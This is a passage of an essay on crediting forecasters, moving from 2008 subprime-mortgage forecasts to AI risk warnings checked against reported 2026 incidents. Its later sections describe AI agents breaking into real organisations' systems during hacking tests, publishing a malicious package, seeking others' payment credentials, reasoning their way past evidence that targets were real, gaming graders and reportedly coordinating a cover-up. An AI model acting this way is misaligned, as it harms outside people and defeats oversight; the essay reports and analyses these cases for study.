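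| Probability of a meltdown | Expected loss on the whole pool | Chance of write-offs in the lowest-rated slices |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (Lehman's figure) | 6.0% | 20% |
| 20% | 7.8% | 33% |
| 40% | 10.1% | 49% |
| 100% | 17.1% | 100% |

With 9% of extra interest, the whole pool is a good investment only if the chance of a meltdown is below about 31%. Two investors could therefore agree on every loss in Lehman's table and still disagree about whether to buy, because they disagree about how likely a meltdown is.

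There were good reasons at the time to think the 5% probability was too low, although one crash cannot prove that it was. The IMF had found that 40% of housing booms ended in a bust. Robert Shiller had calculated that American house prices rose by less than 1% a year after inflation between 1890 and 2004. Lehman's five scenarios, weighted by their probabilities, imply average growth of about 5% a year before inflation, after prices had already soared. In the analysts' defence, US house prices had not fallen nationwide in recent history, and many academic economists saw no clear bubble either.

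Analysts at JPMorgan stayed optimistic even after house prices had begun to fall. Their predictions of losses for given house prices were "remarkably accurate", according to Foote and colleagues. But the titles of their housing updates included "early stabilization signs" in December 2006 and "continued stabilization" in March 2007. The September title included "near bottom", and the November title began with "UGLY!"

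The economist Bryan Caplan made the opposite mistake. In *Conditional Insight, Unconditional Disaster*, he recalls telling friends from 2005 onward that house prices had "plateaued", and regrets not seeing what this meant for subprime bonds. A plateau is closer to Lehman's pessimistic scenario than to its meltdown scenario, though Caplan says he was gloomier than the latter. Even so, he thought flat prices were more likely than Lehman's analysts did, and could have made money if he had known their loss figures.

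Predicting whether house prices would keep rising was probably harder than predicting what would happen to the bonds if prices fell. Analysts could study thousands of individual loans to learn how falling prices affect defaults, but they had very few national housing booms to show them how booms end. Caplan considers the price question the easier one, and wonders how experts could get it wrong when they got the bond question right.

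We should therefore judge a conditional forecast separately from the probability assigned to its condition. Lehman's analysts estimated the losses from a fall well but gave the fall too low a probability. Judging them only on having missed the crash would ignore their useful loss estimates. A regulator who read the report in 2005 could have kept those estimates, assigned a higher probability to a fall, and asked which banks would survive it.

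### Two groups of analysts at one bank

UBS had even better reason to be careful. At the height of the boom, its mortgage analysts published reports showing that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out slices of subprime deals rated BBB, a fairly low grade. Meanwhile, UBS was creating and buying collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), each of which bundled 90 to 100 such slices. By June 2008 it had lost $38.2 billion on mortgages, more than any other bank except Citigroup.

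Foote and colleagues explain that the banks' CDO analysts worked separately from the mortgage analysts and used a different method. Mortgage analysts estimated how each homeowner would behave if house prices fell. CDO analysts used past data, in which BBB slices had rarely run into trouble together because house prices had not fallen nationwide. When prices did fall nationwide, the slices failed together.

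Investors took losses on fewer than 10% of the AAA slices that banks made directly from mortgages in 2006, but on about 90% of the AAA slices of that year's CDOs. So the mortgage analysts' forecasts held up well for the original securities, but predicting the CDO losses still required someone to apply those forecasts to the CDOs.

Foote and colleagues suggest that the mortgage analysts at UBS may have lacked a reason to warn others at the bank, or that nobody listened to them, but offer no direct evidence for either explanation. It makes little sense to ask whether UBS as a whole foresaw the danger, because some of its employees had worked out what a fall in house prices would do while others bought the securities that such a fall would destroy.

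### If they knew, why weren't they rich?

People often challenge forecasters by saying that anyone who truly foresaw the crisis would have bet on it and made a fortune. A broader argument from finance theory is that prices would already reflect a foreseeable crash, and this made many economists reluctant to call a bubble.

The two arguments don't fit together well. If prices already reflected everything anyone could foresee, foresight would not make anybody rich, so a forecaster's failure to get rich would not be evidence that they lacked it.

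In 2006 and 2007, John Paulson's hedge fund bought billions of dollars of credit protection on subprime securities. Credit protection works like insurance. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if the security takes losses. Paulson made $15 billion on the bet. He and his colleague Paolo Pellegrini had never traded mortgages, and one potential investor was put off because the biggest names in the mortgage market were much more optimistic than Paulson.

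They noted that American house prices, after inflation, had risen by 1.4% a year between 1975 and 2000, and then by more than 7% a year for five years. They concluded that prices would have to drop by almost 40% to return to their trend, and were bound to fall at some point whatever happened to interest rates or unemployment.

Gerardi and colleagues write that this logic would have earned the two men "a zero on an undergraduate finance exam". Students learn that being above its past trend doesn't make a price likely to fall, because investors who expected a fall would already have sold. The arithmetic also looks doubtful. Five years of growth at 7% instead of 1.4% would leave prices about 31% above trend, and a fall of about 24% would bring them back to it. A 40% fall would be needed only if prices were already well above trend in 2000 or had risen by much more than 7% a year.

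But the exam answer assumes that investors can easily bet against an overpriced asset, which was not true of houses. Someone who thought houses in Phoenix were too expensive could sell their own or decline to buy, but they could not borrow a thousand houses, sell them, and buy them back later at a lower price. As Gerardi and colleagues acknowledge, economists have built models in which bubbles last because investors cannot correct the price.

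Bubbles also appear in laboratory markets. In a 1988 experiment by Vernon Smith and colleagues, people traded an asset whose payments they knew in advance, and still pushed its price far from its value. In a later experiment, most first-time traders didn't expect the downturn. Experienced traders did, but usually expected it later than it came. These markets are small and artificial, but the results are evidence against the claim that prices must already reflect every foreseeable crash.

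Paulson's profit doesn't prove that his reasoning was sound, either. Steve Keen expected Australian house prices to fall by 40%, the same figure as Paulson's, and lost his bet.

### The difficulty of betting against housing

*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) describes the obstacles to betting against housing. Repeated attempts to set up markets in house prices had attracted few traders. A pessimist could borrow and sell shares in house builders, but these don't move exactly with house prices. Borrowing shares costs money, and the lender can ask for them back at a bad moment. If the shares rise, the pessimist may run out of money before they fall.

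Baker's warning of August 2002 illustrates the last danger. Suppose a trader with $50 million could bet directly against the old Case-Shiller index, and bet $100 million on a fall when Baker's paper came out. The index rose by 51% before it peaked, so the trader would have lost everything by 2006. Prices eventually fell to 2% below their level at the time of the warning, so even a trader with unlimited money and patience would have made only $2 million on the same bet, after about nine years.

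Credit protection was a better bet because the buyer could lose only the fees. But buyers could still be right too early. Foote and colleagues show that most of the risky loans from 2000 to 2005 turned out well, including those with no down payment, where fewer than 10% of borrowers were seriously behind two years later. A pessimist who bought protection on loans from 2002 would probably have paid the fees, collected little or nothing, and then had to buy protection again on newer loans.

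Paulson bought his protection around the peak in house prices, when the worst loans were being made. The same bet would have made far less money in 2002, so his fortune came partly from timing. It also depended on finding investors willing to back him. An economist at a university or a think tank could have held the same view without access to this market, so the fact that Baker didn't make $15 billion is no evidence that he doubted what he wrote.

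### What a winning bet tells us

A bet shows that someone thought the odds were good, not that they thought the event was likely. Suppose that protection on a low-rated slice costs $2 a year for every $100 insured, and that within three years the slice will either become worthless or pay in full. The buyer pays at most $6 to win $100, so the bet is worthwhile if the chance of a wipeout is above 6%. Someone who thought that chance was 15%, and that house prices would most likely keep rising, should still have bought.

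The fee is invented, but Lehman's own analysts did give a 20% probability to scenarios bad enough to cause write-offs in the lowest-rated slices. If those write-offs were large, betting against the slices at that price would have made sense on the analysts' own figures. So the winners did not need to be certain of a crash, and may only have noticed that insurance against one was too cheap.

Michael Burry, whose fund made almost $1 billion from a similar bet, had studied the loans in more detail than Paulson. Burry, who had trained as a doctor, read dozens of the legal documents that described the loan pools to find the worst pools. This research is better evidence of understanding than a line through past house prices, because it helped him decide which securities would fail. The documents were public, so other investors could have done the same.

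Both trades paid off because subprime borrowers defaulted, and most of Paulson's profit came from defaults at the end of 2007. The trades are good evidence that the two men foresaw trouble in housing, but they don't show that either expected the panic of September 2008 or the depth of the recession. The two wins may also have been partly luck, like the hits among the 200 imaginary commentators.

### Did the insiders sell their own homes?

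The official inquiry wrote that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions" before the crash. Yet many bankers kept their own money at risk, which would be surprising if they secretly knew what was coming. Executives at Bear Stearns had invested in two of the firm's hedge funds that reported huge subprime losses in 2007, and Lehman's staff owned nearly a third of their company.

These people may have held on out of loyalty, or because their firms expected it. Their home purchases are a better test, since no employer told them when to buy a house. Cheng and colleagues took 400 names from the attendance list of a 2006 Las Vegas conference for people who turned loans into securities. Most were middle managers, such as vice presidents and traders, who dealt with mortgage securities every day. The researchers then searched public property records for every home these people had bought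 or sold.

They compared these managers with two groups who had no special knowledge of housing. One was 400 stock analysts who, like the managers, worked in finance and earned bonuses, but who covered large companies other than house builders. The other was 400 lawyers outside real estate law, matched to the managers by age and place of work. Managers who saw the crash coming should have sold homes in 2004–2006, or at least avoided buying more.

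| Transactions per 100 homeowners | Securitisation managers | Share analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Bought an extra home or a more expensive one, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Bought an extra home or a more expensive one, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
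| Bought an extra home or a more expensive one, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The managers did not sell early, and in 2005 they bought more than either the analysts or the lawyers. After adjusting for age and for who already owned several homes, Cheng and colleagues found that the managers made about seven more of these purchases per 100 homeowners that year than the analysts did, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The gap with the lawyers was smaller and could easily be due to chance.

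The managers were even keener to buy in Southern California, where the boom was much bigger than in New York, although the comparison with the analysts there rests on only 52 people. Over the whole decade, buying and selling homes lowered the managers' returns by 2.7 percentage points more than it lowered the analysts'. Managers whose job was to sell mortgage securities did worse with their own homes than managers who bought the securities, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the sellers knew the securities were bad.

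The managers bought more expensive homes relative to their income during the boom, which is evidence against the idea that they expected a crash but bought anyway because their bonuses were so large. Someone who expected a housing crash should also have expected the bonuses to stop, and bought a cheaper home relative to their income. The average income on the managers' mortgage applications rose from about $246,000 in 2000–2003 to $339,000 in 2004–2006, and their homes went from 3.2 to 3.4 times their income on average. Many sold the homes they had bought in the boom during 2007 and 2008, and the extra sales came mainly from people who had lost their jobs.

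In an early draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) also reported that real estate lawyers did better with their own homes than the managers. If that result is right, people who handled ordinary house sales may have understood the housing market better than people who traded mortgages. The published version includes only lawyers from other fields, so this result deserves less weight than the paper's other findings.

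The researchers could not see the managers' other investments, and some managers may have bet against housing elsewhere. An average over 400 people also can't rule out that a few of them saw the crash coming. The study is strong evidence that most did not expect a crash, but it doesn't show whether they understood how much damage one would do. A manager who agreed with Lehman's analysts that the chance of a meltdown was 5% could have known roughly how much subprime investors would lose in one and still bought a second home.

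## Which warnings about AI risk can be checked, and what has come due?

We can now check the losses that Lehman's analysts estimated in 2005 would follow a fall in house prices, because house prices did fall. Many warnings about artificial intelligence are also conditional, in that they predict disaster if somebody builds a certain kind of system. Nobody has yet built the systems described in the gravest warnings, so we can't check those warnings yet. But the people who gave them also made other predictions, some of which came due in 2026.

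### Four kinds of prediction

Most AI risk warnings are about misaligned AI, which pursues something other than what its makers intended. These warnings contain four kinds of prediction, often mixed in one text.

Dated forecasts of AI capability, such as that AI will outperform the best human programmers by 2027, are the easiest warnings to check. But a correct one doesn't establish a danger, just as a correct forecast of falling house prices didn't establish that banks would fail.

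A prediction about behaviour is a claim about what AI models will do when people give them a goal. For example, they might satisfy the wording of an instruction in a way nobody wanted, or use access nobody gave them.

Other predictions concern companies and governments. In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". Kraus (2025) notes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that the post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, so it is hard to know how literally to take it.

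Finally, a conditional forecast of catastrophe states what will happen to humanity if someone builds an AI far more capable than people.

### What the best-known texts predicted

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early and unusually concrete prediction about how AI would behave. He imagined a robot built only to play chess. Without special precautions, he wrote, it "will try to break into other machines and make copies of itself", because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. He also expected it to resist being switched off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom added in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI might behave well while it was weak and turn on people once it was strong enough to win.

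In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario told almost month by month. They expected superhuman AI to have an impact "exceeding that of the Industrial Revolution". In the story, an AI company automates programming in early 2027 and produces a misaligned system later that year. In one of the two endings, AI wipes out humanity in 2030.

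Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put their conditional forecast in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, they write, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They give no date, because they think the outcome is much easier to predict than the timing. (Steve Keen made the same argument about debt.)

The second *International AI Safety Report*, which a large panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February 2026, was more cautious. It described scenarios in which AI escapes human control with "no clear path to regaining control", but judged that existing systems couldn't do this. It also reported that models were finding loopholes in tests more often.

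Among the sceptics, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They describe what they think is the most likely outcome but give no probabilities. Kapoor and co-authors from both camps give more specific dates in a later piece, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025). They expect models to reach top scores on existing tests by 2028, yet to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029, unless a much stronger kind of AI arrives first.

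Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in January 2025 that the current kind of language model would be obsolete within three to five years. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus listed five things AI wouldn't be able to do in 2029, including cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug.

Bezemer's four criteria, adapted slightly, sort these texts as follows:

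| Text | Gives reasons | Explains how it leads to wider harm | Personal and public | Some timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro (2008) | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Bostrom (2014) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Center for AI Safety statement (2023) | No | No | By signature | No |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| *International AI Safety Report* (2026) | Yes | Yes | As a panel | No |
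| Knight First Amendment Institute (2025) | Yes | Explains why harm is limited | Yes | Loose ("decades") |
| Kapoor (2025) | Yes | No | Yes | 2028 and 2029 |
| LeCun (2025) | Yes | No | Yes | 2028 to 2030 |
| Marcus (2022) | Yes | No | Yes | 2029 |

Most of the warnings fail the timing criterion. *AI 2027* is the only one that meets all four criteria, but it is a scenario, like Wynne Godley's, and some of its authors expected events to take longer than it describes. Forecasters have started grading its predictions for the early months, but its most important events are not due until 2027 or later.

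The sceptics do better on dates, but three of the four fail the second criterion. That is hardly their fault, because someone who expects no disaster has no reason to explain how one would happen.

An undated warning that something will happen, such as Omohundro's, can be proved right but never wrong, and the reverse is true of an undated claim that something will never happen. LeCun made a claim of the second kind in January 2022, when he said that no system trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were soon answering such questions correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor took a similar risk by predicting, with no date, that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections.

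### Claude models on the real internet

Anthropic tests how well its Claude models can hack before releasing them. In a "capture-the-flag" exercise, a model is given a fictional scenario and must extract a secret piece of data from a target machine. In several exercises, the instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, which the first search had missed.

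| Model | What it did to real systems | How it treated its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public store of Python software, and used login details from a computer that installed it to enter a security firm's database | Repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated organisations | Wrote that it was on a copy of the entire internet, then recognised its mistake and stopped |
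| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was a permitted target because it shared a name with the fictional one |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

Mythos 5 needed an email address to publish a package on PyPI, and it needed a phone number to get the email address. It tried to use other people's payment credentials to buy a number, and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. When that failed, it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked and published the package, which fifteen systems installed.

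In July Anthropic said that the incidents were closer to operational failures, and that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew this reading and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model had written.

Anthropic's researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, changing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When they showed individual pieces of evidence to other copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier context, those copies were much more likely to recognise them as signs of a real system. They concluded that the model had reasoned towards the answer that let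 it continue, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task. Opus 4.7 looked better because it attacked much less often once the researchers hinted that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic called the incidents serious but did not think they were a new kind of misalignment. Each model worked alone on the task it had been given, and none tried to hide what it had done. The company wrote that its checks before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe.

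Anthropic has an interest in how people interpret these events, since it sells the models and campaigns for slower AI development. Its finding that newer models behave better is good for sales. But Anthropic also replaced a flattering explanation with an unflattering one, and agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation group, investigate.

The configuration error looks less important in light of a separate case, in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for its own hacking test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%), in ways that affected real people and organisations.

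We can't learn much from the four incidents alone about how often such behaviour happens. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, so the behaviour was very rare overall. But it was common in the circumstances that provoked it. When Anthropic simulated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

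### How well the predictions fit

Omohundro deserves a lot of credit for predicting break-ins and a disregard for other people's safety eighteen years earlier, when no AI was capable of either. Mythos 5 also looked for money it had no right to, purely as a step towards its goal.

But he expected his chess robot to start hacking even though its task had nothing to do with hacking. The Claude models were told to hack and chose the wrong targets, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. None of the models copied itself to other machines or resisted being switched off. These four cases also don't support Bostrom's prediction that AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win, because the models concealed nothing.

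*AI 2027* offered an explanation of the cause. As Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* summarises it, early language models mostly imitated human text, but companies would later train them to complete long tasks, which would give them goals based on succeeding at those tasks. Anthropic's training data give this mixed support. If training rewarded models for reasoning their way around rules, they should do it more often as training continues, but in Mythos 5 mild cases fell from 3.4% of episodes early in training to 2.0% late in training, and in three other models the rate stayed roughly flat. On the other hand, these cases often occurred in badly designed exercises where the intended solution wasn't available or nothing enforced the rules. Anthropic could not find a single root cause.

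In their 2025 essay, the sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that an AI that takes instructions too literally or lacks common sense would fail in less important settings before anyone trusted it with important decisions. The four incidents happened during tests, which partly supports this prediction. But Anthropic's own checks had not revealed how badly Mythos 5 could behave, so a company can't count on such failures showing up in time.

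### Claims of vindication

Most of the public argument was about a different incident, in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that hundreds of agents took part and that they were trying to find out how the test was being graded. OpenAI didn't notice for several days.

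Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, treats this and the other incidents as proof that the warnings were right. He reports that about 1,200 agents coordinated through secret message boards and then attempted a cover-up. That is closer to what Bostrom feared than anything in Anthropic's four cases. Futrelle also quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, who felt the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

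Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, was judging a theory he had helped to develop when he called the Hugging Face hack a textbook example of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. When people objected that the agents were only following instructions, he replied that "that's how misalignment was always going to work". His *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* described the hack as the most predictable thing in the world.

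This is probably too strong. *AI 2027* was published before the hack, so Alexander isn't inventing a forecast in hindsight. But he also says that AI models had been cheating on tests for years. Cheating was already common by 2025, so predicting more of it was easy. It would have been much harder to predict that hundreds of agents meant to work separately would organise themselves to attack another company.

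Marcus also claimed vindication, although he is better known as a sceptic about what AI can do. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), he called the incident "exactly the nightmare I have been warning about for the last three years". But the nightmare he meant was a greedy company making a bad choice while the government stood by. He thinks the agents "actually do what they are programmed to do", which is close to the opposite of Alexander's view.

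Some replies blamed poor security. An article from the University of Sydney called the hack "a gross failure of security governance". Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argued that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents, which were following a logical path to an outside server. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also stressed that Anthropic's incidents began with a configuration error, not with a model deciding to break out.

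Others objected to the word "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) argued that it makes software sound like a person and obscures the real issues. Archer's *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026) also rejected the word but accepted that the systems pose risks.

Anthropic's experiments help settle the argument about security, at least for its own models. The company agrees that isolating the test environments would have prevented the incidents. But if an open connection had been the whole explanation, stronger evidence that the internet was real should have stopped Mythos 5, and it mostly didn't. The incident required both an open connection and a model that would use it. The security explanation is more convincing for Opus 4.7, which responded well to hints about authorisation.

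Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, answers three weaker objections. Some people thought the hack was a marketing stunt, but the column points out that law enforcement got involved and that few customers want a model its maker can't control. Others argued that software has no intentions, or that the models had merely learned from stories about hackers. Neither argument would reduce the harm to a company whose data an AI had stolen.

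The suspicion that these disclosures are marketing predates the 2026 incidents. In late 2025 Anthropic reported that an AI had carried out a large cyberattack with almost no human oversight. LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to scare politicians into restricting their competitors, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. The 2026 incidents make it harder to dismiss every such disclosure as self-serving, since Hugging Face and the British institute reported incidents as well. They don't prove LeCun wrong about the 2025 report, though, because people had started the attack it described.

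The economist Tyler Cowen read the OpenAI incident differently, noting that little harm had come of it. Alexander compared this to hearing warnings of a hurricane and relaxing because the first cloud brings only light rain. Alexander has a point, since the subprime losses of early 2007 also looked containable. But most small financial losses don't lead to a panic, so a mild first case should reassure us slightly unless we have other reasons to expect worse.

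Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who takes misalignment seriously, gave the most useful caution. He suspected that OpenAI had never given some of the models involved any alignment training (training meant to make them behave as intended), in which case the hack couldn't show that such training fails. He worried that people who claimed too much would "look foolish when more evidence comes out". The Anthropic incidents are better evidence on whether alignment training fails, because they involved production models.

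### What the companies did

The incidents also tested predictions that companies would put speed and sales ahead of safety. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises in which the model could earn a reward only by accepting that a task was impossible, and one without them. Employees found the version without the exercises much more usable. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the normal variation between training runs, and Anthropic chose it. The company now calls this choice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

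Months before the hack, two OpenAI employees told executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to proceed as fast as possible to release the models on time, according to a *New York Times* report that Marcus reproduces. The employees named the company, the models and the weakness, so their warning was more specific than any of the published ones. They would still fail Bezemer's third criterion, because they gave the warning in private emails. Anyone at UBS who warned only colleagues about mortgages would fail it too.

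Some later events went against the gloomier predictions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had paused training after the hack, though he didn't make clear how much of it. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development if necessary. Yudkowsky's remark about not "even trying very hard" is too vague to mark right or wrong, though it would be hard to say that of these people.

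### If the disaster never comes

Warnings can lead people to prevent the disaster, and afterwards it looks as if there was never any danger. The best-known example is the Year 2000 problem. Many old programs stored years as two digits, so they would have treated 1 January 2000 as 1 January 1900. Experts warned of failures in banking, power and transport. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong.

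Critics of the spending on Y2K repairs note that countries that did much less, such as Italy and Russia, also had few problems. Defenders answer that these countries depended less on computers and benefited when foreign suppliers fixed shared software. The best evidence comes from systems that nobody repaired. At a hospital in Sheffield, England, a date error made a program miscalculate the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome. Such failures show that the danger was real in at least some places, but a few of them can't establish whether the whole effort was worth its cost.

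The housing warnings had a milder form of this problem. If regulators had tightened lending in 2002 and prices had levelled off, Dean Baker's warning would now look like a false alarm.

AI warnings are easier to check in one way, because researchers can rerun a model but not an economy. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack once it recognised that its targets were real. When researchers restarted it from earlier points, it continued the attack most of the time, so the good outcome was partly luck, and the first transcript alone could have made the model look safe. Anthropic also took a partly trained version of Mythos 5 and gave it more of the exercises that the company had left out. This version averaged 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

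A company can test whether alignment training prevents an incident by training a second model without it and seeing whether the incident occurs. This works for break-ins on a simulated network, though a model may behave differently in a simulation than on a real network. Nobody could safely run such an experiment on the takeover that *AI 2027* describes.

### If nobody is left to keep score

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He is unusual in giving both a probability and a period, so in principle his forecast can be scored for accuracy, although nobody would be alive to score it if the disaster happened.

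If the disaster doesn't happen, the score will give little evidence about whose forecast was better. Suppose Hubinger's figure is 10% and a sceptic's is 1%. After ten years without a disaster, Hubinger gets a Brier score of 0.01 and the sceptic gets 0.0001. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should then favour the sceptic by only 52% to 48%.

Lerch and colleagues described the forecaster's dilemma, in which judging forecasts only after disasters favors those who always predicted disaster. Forecasts of extinction have the reverse problem. People can judge them only if extinction hasn't happened, so those who always predicted safety will look best, whatever the true odds were. The 2008 crisis didn't pose this problem, because people could still judge the forecasts after it happened.

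Evidence about extinction therefore has to come from predictions about smaller events. Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast depends on claims about how trained systems behave, which experiments can test long before anyone builds a superintelligence. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) review the year's incidents partly for this reason in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. The incidents support the claim that companies can't yet reliably control their models' goals, but they don't show that a superintelligence would kill everyone, which requires several further steps of argument.

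The same restraint should apply to sceptics. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor said that readers who had come round to their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing might not have understood it. Their thesis was about how slowly technology spreads through society, and one weak product was little evidence of that.

### One idea, many authors

Bezemer could list people because most of the twelve had made their own calculations about particular countries, but the main ideas about AI risk came from a much larger group. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. Omohundro explained why a machine with a harmless purpose might seek resources, and Bostrom made the argument famous. In 2016 researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities described how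 a system could exploit flaws in the way its designers measure success. One of them was Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

When Mythos 5 published its malicious package, it bore out a warning that Amodei, the head of its own company, had helped to write. He also signed the 2023 statement. It seems odd to honour him for foreseeing a danger that his company went on to demonstrate, but Bezemer's criteria provide no way to take that into account.

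Credit tends to go to whoever is best known for an idea. In a blog post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote of "having failed to see as far ahead as they did" and urged readers to change their minds too. Yudkowsky and Soares have warned about AI for longer and more insistently than most people. But Omohundro's 2008 paper made the specific prediction that came true in 2026, that an AI would break into other people's computers to get its task done. Omohundro drew on older economic theory about how rational agents behave.

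## How could credit for AI risk warnings be given fairly?

Everyone who drew up a list after 2008 started from the crash and worked back to the people who seemed to have foreseen it. With AI, most of the outcomes that matter are still to come, so people can settle the rules for giving credit before anyone knows who will gain from them. The failures of the 2008 lists suggest six rules:

1. Write down the claim, its date and the name of a judge in advance. Otherwise forecasts improve in the retelling, as Fred Harrison's did, and nobody can check whether the judges were neutral.
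2. Keep every forecast, including the misses. A list of successes, like Dirk Bezemer's, can't expose a stopped clock.
3. Score a conditional forecast separately from the probability of its condition. A single mark would have hidden how good the Lehman analysts' loss estimates were.
4. Compare each forecast with what other people said at the time. Otherwise a safe forecast, such as a recession "within years", earns as much as a bold one.
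5. Agree beforehand what a near miss would show. Steve Keen said that he had the right cause but the wrong direction for Australia, and nobody had settled what that was worth.
6. Credit the origin of an idea separately from its spread. Otherwise the best-known person gets the credit for both.

A simple formula covers the comparison between two forecasters:

credit to A over B, in bits = log₂(A's probability for what happened ÷ B's probability for what happened)

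This is the difference between their logarithmic scores, in bits. One bit means that A thought the outcome twice as likely as B did, and a negative number is credit to B.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, followed most of these rules in early 2022. They had been arguing about whether AI would advance smoothly or in sudden jumps, and wanted something to bet on. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school pupils get nine hours to solve six very hard problems. Christiano recorded in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) that he gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

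The two men bet credit, and Christiano set the amounts in advance. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get log₂(16 ÷ 8) = 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would get log₂(92 ÷ 84), or about an eighth of a bit. The unequal amounts are fair because both men thought Christiano would probably win. If the true chance of a gold was 8%, Yudkowsky would lose 0.04 bits on average, and if it was 16%, he would gain 0.05.

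In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's six problems. According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, three former medallists graded each proof and agreed on the marks, which totalled 35 out of 42. Google's system solved the same five problems. An online prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and a commenter on the original post reports that Christiano confirmed it.

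| | Yudkowsky (16%) | Christiano (8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, given the gold | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Logarithmic score, given the gold | 1.83 | 2.53 |
| Brier score if there had been no gold | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Logarithmic score if there had been no gold | 0.17 | 0.08 |

Yudkowsky won his bit and was right that Christiano's figure was too low, but he had thought the gold unlikely. A forecast of 50% would have given him a better logarithmic score, 0.69.

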